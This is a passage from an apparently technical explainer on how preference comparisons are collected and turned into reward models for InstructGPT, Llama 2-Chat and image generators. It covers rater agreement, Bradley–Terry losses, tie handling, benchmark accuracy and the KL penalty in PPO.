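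Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, each with its own guidelines. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe, so an annotator making a single overall choice would have to decide which matters more. Separate comparisons leave that decision to the developers, who can combine the two kinds of judgment later.

In the safety task, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. A preference alone can't show that the better of two answers was still unsafe. Only 18% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe alternative. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotator's choice in 94.3% of the pairs where only the preferred answer was safe, but in 56.9% of those where both were safe and 59.9% of those where both were unsafe.

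Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer answer. This removes careless clicks, but also any case where a thoughtful annotator found the safe answer so cautious that it was useless. The remaining data therefore contains no example in which another quality outweighed safety.

For the final comparison with other companies' models, Meta recombined the criteria and asked which answer was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". In both language projects, the people who judged the finished model answered a different question from the people who supplied its training data. A model can therefore do well in training and badly in such an evaluation, or the reverse, even if everyone judged carefully.

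Pick-a-Pic had no comparable guidelines. Users picked the image they preferred and could weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt however they liked. This avoids imposing the researchers' definition of a good image, but nobody can tell from a click whether a user chose an image for its beauty or for how well it matched the prompt.

### How often the raters agreed

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and the unscreened second group 77.3% (±1.3). Evidently a team doesn't need screening to reach this level of agreement, although the two groups may not have judged equally hard comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues consider both rates high for such a complex task, noting that even the researchers in the 2020 summarisation study agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

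Meta measured agreement on a different task, in which three annotators compared an answer from the finished Llama 2-Chat with one from a rival model. They used a seven-point scale that ran from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Touvron and colleagues report agreement as Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit when annotators choose nearby points on the scale and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with lower values for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and higher values when one model was clearly better.

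Meta's values look much lower than OpenAI's 72.6% mostly because they are corrected for chance. Two raters who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so the same kind of correction turns OpenAI's 72.6% into (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.45, and its 77.3% into about 0.55. Meta's figures are therefore no evidence that its annotators were worse. They also don't establish that the two companies' raters agreed equally well, because rating on a seven-point scale with partial credit is different from choosing between two options.

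Human experts scored 68.0% on Pick-a-Pic, which uses yet another scale. Kirstain and colleagues gave an expert one point for matching the user's choice, half a point if only one of the two had declared a tie, and nothing otherwise. Random guessing scores 56.8% under these rules, so the experts got only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The score also measures agreement between outsiders and the user, while OpenAI measured agreement among outsiders.

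### Errors, close calls and differences in taste

To turn an agreement rate into an error rate, a developer needs some model of why raters disagree. The simplest assumes that every pair has a true order, which each rater finds independently with probability q. Two raters agree if they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Ignoring ties, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that a rater picks the right label with probability q of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. If three raters judge each pair and the majority wins, the result is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 93%, which cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%.

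Collecting three labels per pair may not be worth the money. It costs as much as collecting single labels on three times as many pairs, and a reward model trained on many pairs can average out independent errors. If this model of disagreement were correct, OpenAI's decision to have one contractor judge most comparisons would be easy to defend.

But other explanations produce the same agreement rate. If raters always agree on the 45% of pairs where one answer is obviously better, and choose at random on the other 55%, two raters will agree on all of the first group and about half of the second, which again comes to about 72.6%. In that case, extra raters wouldn't make the labels more accurate, because a majority vote on an evenly matched pair would still be random. Meta's grades suggest that this explanation is partly right, because they show that comparisons vary widely in difficulty.

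Or suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of raters have one taste and 16% have the opposite taste. Two raters picked at random again agree 72.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three picks the larger group's choice 93% of the time. A developer who believed the first explanation would think the data had become cleaner, but the extra raters would only have outvoted the smaller group more reliably.

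| Why raters disagree | Two different raters agree | Result of a majority of three | Same rater agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 72.6% | True order 93% of the time | 72.6% |
| Obvious pairs and coin flips | 72.6% | No improvement on one rater | 72.6% |
| Two opposite tastes | 72.6% | Larger group's choice 93% of the time | 100% |

The last column suggests a simple test, in which a developer shows raters some of the same comparisons again after they have forgotten their first choices. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If they repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, the disagreement reflects something stable about them, such as their taste or how they read the instructions.

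Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models hadn't merely learned the habits of particular people. It doesn't show that all the contractors had the same taste, because a minority with different preferences spread across all five groups would be outnumbered in every version of the test.

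Confusion about the task doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. All 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 agreed strongly. But they may still have applied the instructions differently.

All these causes of disagreement are probably present at once, in proportions that vary with the prompt. Rater error explains most disagreements about the boiling point of water but only a minority of those about a poem. An overall agreement rate combines such cases, so a developer learns more by having several people judge a sample of each kind of prompt than by measuring the overall rate more precisely.

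### What a single score does with several tastes

A reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but not the identity of the rater or the standard they applied. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that when hidden context affects people's choices, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here is an answer's average rate of winning against the other answers, across all raters.

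Suppose a writer asks for feedback on a short story and the model offers a blunt critique, a gentle critique and a gentle critique that rambles. Sixty per cent of raters rank them blunt, gentle, rambling. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank them gentle, rambling, blunt. Raters prefer the blunt critique to each of the others 60% of the time, so it would win a two-way vote against either. But they prefer the gentle critique to the blunt one 40% of the time and to the rambling one every time, an average of 70%, compared with 60% for the blunt critique. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the reward model gives the gentle critique the highest score.

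Without the rambling critique among the candidates, the blunt one would have won 60 to 40. So an answer that nobody ranks first can determine which of the other two the model learns to produce. When developers choose which models generate the candidates, they are therefore also choosing how to settle disagreements, though few would think of it that way.

The gentle critique may well be the best compromise, since it does the least harm if most people only slightly prefer bluntness and the rest hate it. But a ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel, so the outcome would be the same if the 60% felt strongly and the 40% hardly minded. Meta's grades record some of this difference, though one annotator's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better". Whichever answer wins, the policy learns to give it to everyone, including writers who would have said which kind of feedback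 they wanted if asked.

Instructions can create hidden context even when raters have identical tastes. If some contractors judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, and the developer pools their labels, the same answer can win some comparisons and lose others because the raters were answering different questions. Meta avoids this by using separate tasks, so it has a record of which question each annotator was answering.

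Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range means people probably disagree about the answer, and training can then favour answers that score reasonably well even at the bottom of their range. In their experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. This cautious approach avoids answers that some people would find terrible, but it still gives everyone the same answer.

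### Scores for groups and for single users

Ouyang and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to replace the single score with models that can take on the preferences of a particular group, so that people can use a model whose values they endorse. They note that someone has to decide which groups get a model and how people can opt out, and that a model that suits its users can still affect everyone else. Groups are also a crude way to predict what a person wants. Zhang and colleagues found a range of values within each country, so a model for the average Brazilian would still disappoint many Brazilians.

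A reward model for each person avoids this problem, but few people make enough choices to train one from scratch. PAT, a method by Bai and colleagues, learns most of the model once for all users. They used a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to mark about 512 features such as art style, colour palette and mood as present or absent in 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images. They compressed these features into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each one. A user's reward is a weighted sum of the 50 scores. Only the weights differ between users, so the method estimates only 50 numbers from each person's past choices.

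Even 50 numbers are a lot to estimate from a dozen choices. Bai and colleagues therefore write each person's weights as a common set, learned from everyone, plus a personal deviation, and they penalise large deviations. A person's weights stay close to the common set when their history is short and can move further from it as their history grows.

The test of PAT covered 631 Pick-a-Pic users and held out 50 choices from each. The reward model predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices correctly with personal weights, compared with 69.5% when everyone shared the same weights. The improvement was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points whether users had short or long histories. However, only 66 users had 11 to 20 choices for the model to learn from, while 390 had more than 60, so the overall result mostly describes heavy users.

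The result is also evidence that some of the disagreement between users in Pick-a-Pic is stable. If users differed only through random errors, a person's own past choices could not predict their next choice better than the whole population's choices do. The result doesn't prove that users have different tastes, because they wrote their own prompts and seldom judged the same images. Someone who mostly asks for cartoons may need different weights because cartoons call for different standards, even if everyone would judge a given cartoon the same way.

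Because the application keeps the winning image, one image can appear in many of a user's pairs. If some of these pairs are in the training data and others in the test data, a method can gain accuracy by fitting that user's favourites. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split would prevent this. Without that safeguard, the 7.6-point advantage may be overstated.

Bai and colleagues also used the personal rewards to make new images. They left the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, unchanged and adjusted the initial noise to raise the image's personal score. The results suited the user better than the generator's ordinary images in 63.0% of comparisons. An earlier method that fine-tunes the generator on user preferences reached 58.5%, and adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt reached 55.7%.

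But GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons, using a profile it had inferred from ten of the user's recorded choices. The users never saw the images. PickScore was higher for the personalised image only 47.6% of the time, and three other general-purpose scores showed no consistent advantage either. These results could mean that the images suit one person without being better on average, or that GPT-5.5 misjudged what the users liked. Only asking the users could show which explanation is right.

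Researchers are also working on personal rewards for text. Bai and colleagues cite *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), among others. The distinction between error and taste matters more for text. A reader who likes short answers should probably get them, but one who keeps choosing confident, false medical advice shouldn't get more of it. A reward model fitted to one reader's choices would learn either preference in the same way. It seems safer to let personal weights govern matters such as length, tone and style, and to judge correctness by the same standard for every user.

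Personalisation also requires data that many developers might prefer not to keep. Fitting personal weights requires a dataset that links each choice to a rater, as Pick-a-Pic does with anonymous user IDs. These links let a developer separate taste from error, but they also create a profile of the rater. Bai and colleagues warn that a person's history and fitted weights may reveal sensitive information, and that personalised generation can reinforce biased preferences.

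## Training a model to predict preferences

A reward model gives each output a single score, but a comparison only shows which of two outputs someone preferred. To turn these choices into scores, OpenAI, Meta and the Pick-a-Pic team all used an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every answer to a prompt has a positive strength, and a rater chooses an answer with a probability equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. An answer with a strength of 3 then beats one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. If an answer's score r is the natural logarithm of its strength, the chance that A beats B is

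P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, this means lowering the loss

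loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The size of the correction to the score difference equals the probability the network gave to the choice the rater didn't make. A pair the network gets badly wrong therefore changes it much more than one it already predicts correctly with 95% confidence, which has little effect. This means a careless click on an obviously worse answer does more damage than one between two similar answers.

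If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the average loss over their choices is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. A larger difference would lower the loss on the majority's choices but raise it by more on the minority's. The size of the difference therefore reflects, in principle, how divided the raters are. But only one contractor judged most of OpenAI's comparisons, so the network has to learn how divided raters would be from similar pairs.

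The formula limits which preferences a reward model can represent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the score differences add up. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. Raters never compare answers to different prompts, so nothing in the loss guarantees that a story with a score of 2 is better than a recipe with a score of 1. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0. Touvron and colleagues tested whether scores were meaningful across prompts by having three annotators grade individual answers on a seven-point scale. Average reward scores rose with the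 human grades, so the scores worked as rough grades even though training had used only comparisons.

### OpenAI's loss and its batches

OpenAI's contractors ranked K answers to each prompt x, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over all the resulting pairs:

loss = −(1 / (K choose 2)) × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the answer the contractor ranked higher, y_l is the other one, and E is an average over the dataset. A ranking of K answers has (K choose 2) pairs. Dividing by this number keeps a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a prompt with four answers (6 pairs).

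Shuffling the pairs caused overfitting at OpenAI because a network updates its parameters once per batch of examples. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling can lead to eight updates on the same answer in a single pass through the data. Going through the dataset several times has the same effect, and Ouyang and colleagues found that this quickly made predictions on new data worse.

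Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element limits each answer to one update. It also saves a lot of computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Each batch had 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

### Meta's margins

The plain loss ignores how much better an annotator found the preferred answer. Meta had collected this information, and Touvron and colleagues used it by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

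loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. They tried two sets of margins:

| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

With a margin of 1, the scores have to differ by 2 to give the same loss as a difference of 1 without a margin. Training therefore moves the scores further apart when the annotator saw a clear difference.

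Margins raised average accuracy on the helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs with a "significantly better" answer, but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. The scores are also harder to interpret, because a difference of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

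For the safety model, Touvron and colleagues also added a loss term based on the annotators' safe and unsafe labels. At a fixed score cutoff, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at comparing pairs of answers rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so a test based on comparisons alone would have missed most of the improvement.

### PickScore's loss and its treatment of ties

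PickScore calculates its score differently from the language reward models, which process the prompt and the answer together. It uses one network to turn the prompt into a list of numbers and another to turn the image into a list of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

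T is a learned scaling factor. PickScore started from CLIP and uses the same design. CLIP's inner product is high when a caption fits an image, and Kirstain and colleagues retrained the network so that the inner product is high when a user would choose the image.

They recorded each judgment as a pair of probabilities, p. It is (1, 0) if the user preferred the first image, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. PickScore's predicted probabilities, q, come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

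loss = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂)

For a clear choice, one term is zero and the other is the plain Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is zero when the two scores are equal and grows with the difference between them.

Kirstain and colleagues also weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt. If a user made 20 choices for the same panda prompt, each gets a twentieth of the weight of a choice for a prompt that appears only once. Like OpenAI's division by the number of pairs, this stops a few prompts from dominating. But the 20 choices can still fall into different batches, so an image that won many of them can be used in many updates. Overfitting was probably a smaller danger because training was short. The 4,000 updates used 128 examples each, or 512,000 in total, which is less than one full pass through the training data.

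Comparing the preferred image with images from other prompts as well as the rejected one, which makes the loss closer to CLIP's original, reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 65.2%. Part of the reason may be that telling a panda from a bicycle is much easier than choosing the better of two images of pandas, and doesn't teach the network much about preferences.

### One pair under all three losses

Suppose a reward model gives one output a score of 3 and another a score of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first has a 73% chance of winning. If the rater did prefer it, the loss depends on the project and, for Meta, on the grade:

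| Project | What the rater recorded | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | First answer ranked higher | 0.31 |
| InstructGPT | Tie | None, as the pair is dropped |
| Llama 2-Chat | First answer significantly better | 0.69 with small margins, 2.13 with large |
| Llama 2-Chat | First answer better | 0.54 or 1.31 |
| Llama 2-Chat | First answer slightly better | 0.41 or 0.69 |
| Llama 2-Chat | First answer negligibly better | 0.31 |
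| PickScore | First image preferred | 0.31 |
| PickScore | Tie | 0.12 |

These are the losses before any weighting by prompt. With Meta's large margins, a "significantly better" grade gives this correctly ranked pair a higher loss than an ordinary pair with the scores the wrong way round. The correction depends on the slope of the loss, which is 0.27 for a clear choice in InstructGPT or PickScore and 0.88 for Meta's large margin. For a tie in PickScore, the slope is 0.23 in the opposite direction, which brings the scores closer together. A tie therefore affects this pair almost as much as a clear choice does, although its loss is much smaller.

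### Size and starting point

OpenAI built its reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number. It used this model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict choices better, but its training was unstable and PPO would have needed much more compute. In early experiments, policies trained with 6-billion-parameter reward models were equally strong. Using one reward model throughout also made policies of different sizes easier to compare.

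Touvron and colleagues at Meta started their reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that hasn't learned an obscure fact can't distinguish it from a confidently stated falsehood, and may give the falsehood a higher score. They also found that larger reward models were more accurate, and that accuracy was still rising with more data when they stopped collecting it.

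OpenAI's experience is only weak evidence against Meta's argument. Its contractors mostly judged answers to open-ended requests, which differ largely in whether they follow the instruction. A small network may learn to judge that easily and still fail on questions that require specialised knowledge. OpenAI also found the reward model's starting point less important than Meta did. Ouyang and colleagues write in their main text that the reward model started from the SFT model, but explain in the appendix that the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, mostly for historical reasons. Other starting points gave similar results.

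Meta trained separate reward models on its helpfulness and safety comparisons, because a single model would need to recognise dangerous requests as well as good answers. The safety model's training mix also included 10% helpfulness data, which especially improved its accuracy when both answers were safe.

PickScore took by far the least computation to train. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H in less than an hour on eight Nvidia A100 chips, without searching for better training settings. This makes it practical for other researchers to repeat the training with different data.

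### What the accuracy figures mean

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the output that a person chose. The three projects' results look roughly similar:

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4%, or 69.6% for contractors left out of training | 63.2% for helpfulness, 64.5% for safety | 70.5% |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 56.8% |
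| Undecided raters | Ties dropped | Annotators had to choose | Ties count, with half points |

The reported accuracies don't establish that OpenAI had the best reward model and Meta the worst, because Meta's test included pairs that annotators had marked as unsure, which a contractor at OpenAI could have declared a tie. On Meta's safety test, accuracy ranged from 94.3% for "significantly better" answers to 55.3% for "negligibly better" ones, so the average depends heavily on how many close calls the test contains. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on the clear pairs the most important for improving the chat model. This seems right, since the chat model loses little when the reward model picks the slightly worse of two good answers.

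The same model can also score very differently on different datasets. Meta's helpfulness model reached 63.2% accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's, 75.5% on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset. It scored lowest on Meta's comparisons even though they made up half of its training mix, which also included public datasets like the other three. The likely reason is that Meta's annotators often compared two good answers from similar models.

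Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can be. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so its reward model, which was right 72.4% of the time, predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would. A model that always picked the majority's favourite could do better, with an accuracy between 73% and 84% depending on why the contractors disagreed. OpenAI's model may therefore have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

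PickScore's baseline is above 50% because of the half points for ties. A program that always predicts a tie gets half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every tie, so it would score 56.8% if about 14% of the test examples were ties. An existing program that predicts images' attractiveness also scored exactly 56.8%, as it would if its best strategy was to call everything a tie.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it beat the human experts' 68.0%, though they note that the experts didn't know what the users had in mind. PickScore didn't know this either, but it had learned from more than half a million choices by the same kind of users, while the experts had only the prompt and their own taste to go on. The result is good evidence that PickScore learned something about these users' preferences, but not that it judges images better than people do. A fairer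 test would compare PickScore's accuracy with how often users repeat their own earlier choices.

The lead is also uncertain. The test had 500 examples, so 2.5 percentage points is only 12 or 13 examples, and a different sample could have given a noticeably different gap. Kirstain and colleagues report very little variation between three training runs, but this doesn't measure how much the gap depends on which examples were chosen for the test.

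A larger test gives stronger support for PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user choices to rank 45 image generators and settings with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then repeated the ranking using each scoring program's predictions instead of the users' choices. PickScore's ratings correlated with the users' at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for its closest competitor and 0.31 for the original CLIP-H. PickScore can do well on this test even though it is wrong about many individual pairs, because some of its mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

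### Newer reward models for text

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) still train their reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, but *RewardBench 2* tests reward models in a harder way. For most prompts, the model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% of them come from previously unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so developers are less likely to have already trained on them.

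This test mostly measures whether an answer is correct, whereas the tests in the three older projects measure whether somebody chose it. Programs check whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers checked every maths example by hand. A reward model that has learned to favour convincing mistakes could predict ordinary raters' choices well but do badly on this test. The test is less useful for qualities such as warmth or humour, where there is no correct answer.

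One category measures how reward models handle ties. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should give them all similar scores, each higher than that of any wrong answer. The test therefore also compares the gap between right and wrong answers with the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reward model that scored red far above the other colors would train the policy to keep answering red, making its answers less varied without making them more correct.

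In Malik and colleagues' results, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. General-purpose language models can also be prompted to choose or grade answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% as a judge and was the best listed model at maths, with 89.8%. So in 2025 a small specialised model could beat a much larger general one on average, but not on every kind of task. Newer general models would probably score higher.

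Malik and colleagues also trained reward models to find out which choices matter. The starting model made a large difference. Reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known for its mathematical ability, judged maths better than those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This supports Meta's view that a reward model depends on what its starting model already knows. But Malik and colleagues disagree with OpenAI and Meta about stopping after one pass through the data, as eight of their 18 best reward models were trained on it twice.

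### Newer reward models for images

Image reward models have changed more than text ones since 2023. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) classes both PickScore and its newer competitor HPSv3 as Bradley–Terry models, but HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that processes the prompt and the image together. In *HPSv3* (2025), Ma, Shui and colleagues trained the model on 1.17 million comparisons, which include images from older and newer generators and high-quality photographs.

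HPSv3 predicts each image's score as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single value. The chance that the first image wins is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over both curves. If the first image's mean is higher by 1, single-value scores would give it a 73% chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 1 for both curves, that chance falls to about 67%. The network can therefore represent uncertainty about an image without changing its mean score, which makes it less sensitive to mistaken labels.

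Ma and colleagues also cleaned the labels. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except those from users of Midjourney, an image generator, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence went into training. This reduces errors but costs much more than OpenAI's use of one contractor per comparison. The filter also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ, so the model gets few examples of real disagreement.

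The next version, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds 212,000 comparisons between images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator missing from HPSv3's training data. Annotators judged separately how well an image followed the prompt and how good it looked, much as Meta separated helpfulness from safety. The reward model also estimates how capable the generator is and accounts for how far the generator's reinforcement learning has progressed. On HPSv3's test, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.7%.

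Some of this gain may not help in fine-tuning. Many preference datasets compare images from different generators, and a network that can recognise the stronger generator can often guess which image people preferred without judging the images themselves. During fine-tuning, all the images come from the same generator, so recognising it doesn't help.

Another problem is that the new dataset's own test excludes every human judgment that HPSv3 and a vision-language model both disagreed with, which removed about three in ten pairs. Many of these judgments were probably mistakes, but removing them also made the test easier for a successor to HPSv3. That successor's accuracy of 79.1% on appearance and 88.1% on following the prompt would probably have been lower on the unfiltered data.

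On the Pick-a-Pic comparisons, *HPSv3++* reports 72.2% for HPSv3 and 70.5% for the new model. PickScore also scored 70.5% in 2023, with a much smaller network. PickScore may have done so well because it learned from the same users whose choices make up the test. It is also possible that the remaining errors mostly reflect individual taste, which would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that personal weights improved predictions for Pick-a-Pic users by 7.6 points. In that case, better networks alone won't raise the score much.

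### Whether higher accuracy gives a better model

Touvron and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. The evidence for this is clearest when the reward model is used in the simplest way, to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs. When Kirstain and colleagues had models each choose one image out of 100, people preferred PickScore's choice to that of the less accurate CLIP-H 71.3% of the time. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher test scores also picked better answers to coding and maths problems.

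Malik and colleagues checked this on a larger scale with 113 reward models. Tulu 3, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each problem from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's average on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. A benchmark score is therefore a good guide for a developer who only wants to select the best of several answers.

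A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better policy when used for fine-tuning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues later used 17 reward models to fine-tune Tulu 3 with PPO. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50% to 69% produced similarly good ones.

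The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model, even if it had a high benchmark score, and when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Even a small mismatch could cause problems, as when a reward model built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 was used with a Tulu policy that was also based on Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a successful reward model to their own model rather than download the top-ranked one.

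This fits with how PPO works. Selecting the best of 16 answers leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of text. PPO changes the policy after every batch, so the reward model soon has to score the unfamiliar answers that Touvron and colleagues warned about. Meta addresses this problem directly by collecting new comparisons from each version of Llama 2-Chat, while a fixed benchmark can't measure it.

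Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly but give all the answers nearly the same score, which would give PPO only a weak signal for favouring the good ones. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues (2025) showing that the results of RLHF depend on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy. For example, as one generator improved and its images became more alike, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of its successor's scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But the successor's training loss directly encourages a wide spread, so the spread alone doesn't show that it judges the images better.

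The HPSv3++ paper also reports a human evaluation of the fine-tuned generators. Qwen-Image was trained once with HPSv3 and once with HPSv3++, using the same settings, and 12 annotators compared the results for 100 prompts. They preferred the images from the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is a large difference for a direct comparison, but the new reward model was more accurate, gave more varied scores and had learned from Qwen-Image's own pictures, so the experiment can't show which of these advantages produced the better images.

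## Fine-tuning the language models

Once the reward model can score answers, developers use its scores to train the chat model. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train InstructGPT. Meta mostly trained Llama 2-Chat to imitate its own highest-scoring answers, and added PPO at the end. Many later developers have used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

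### The supervised starting point

Both companies first trained their models to imitate written answers. OpenAI trained its SFT models on the contractors' examples for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting the wording of unseen answers, but Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes still raised both the scores the reward model gave them and their human ratings. An answer can be good without matching a contractor's wording, so they chose the final SFT model by its reward score.

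Meta began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of those examples in favour of a smaller number from its own vendors. This improved the results notably. It stopped collecting after 27,540 examples and trained on them for two epochs. The training loss covered only the answer tokens, so the model learned to write answers rather than prompts.

### One round of PPO at OpenAI

The policy for InstructGPT started from a shorter supervised run, with two passes through the contractors' answers and 10% pretraining text mixed in. Each round of PPO then had five steps:

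1. Draw 512 prompts from the roughly 31,000 that customers had written.
2. Have the policy write one answer to each prompt.
3. Score each answer with the 6-billion-parameter reward model.
4. Subtract a penalty that depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting model on that answer.
5. Update the policy so that answers with a high remaining reward become more likely.

The last step needs a standard for a high score, because a score of 1 may be excellent for a difficult request and poor for an easy one. OpenAI therefore trained another 6-billion-parameter network, the value function, which started as a copy of the reward model, to predict the reward an answer would earn. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer earns more than the value function predicted, and less likely if it earns less.

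PPO also limits how much the policy learns from one set of answers. Once an update has made a token 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the answer, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective. The same applies to a 20% reduction. OpenAI split the 512 answers into eight groups, updated the policy once on each, then had the updated policy write new answers. The full run used 256,000 answers, or 500 rounds and about eight answers per prompt.

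### How the KL penalty can change which answer wins

The 20% limit applies to each round separately, so over 500 rounds the policy could still move a long way from where it started. The KL penalty restricts this total movement. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy earns

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave the same answer. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02.

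Suppose the policy writes two answers about the moon landing, each 100 tokens long. The reward model gives answer A the higher score, but A's tokens are on average about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, which adds up to a log ratio of about 40 over 100 tokens. Answer B is close to what the starting model would have written, with a log ratio of 5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
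|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio | 40 | 5 |
| Penalty with β = 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reward after the penalty | 1.2 | 1.4 |

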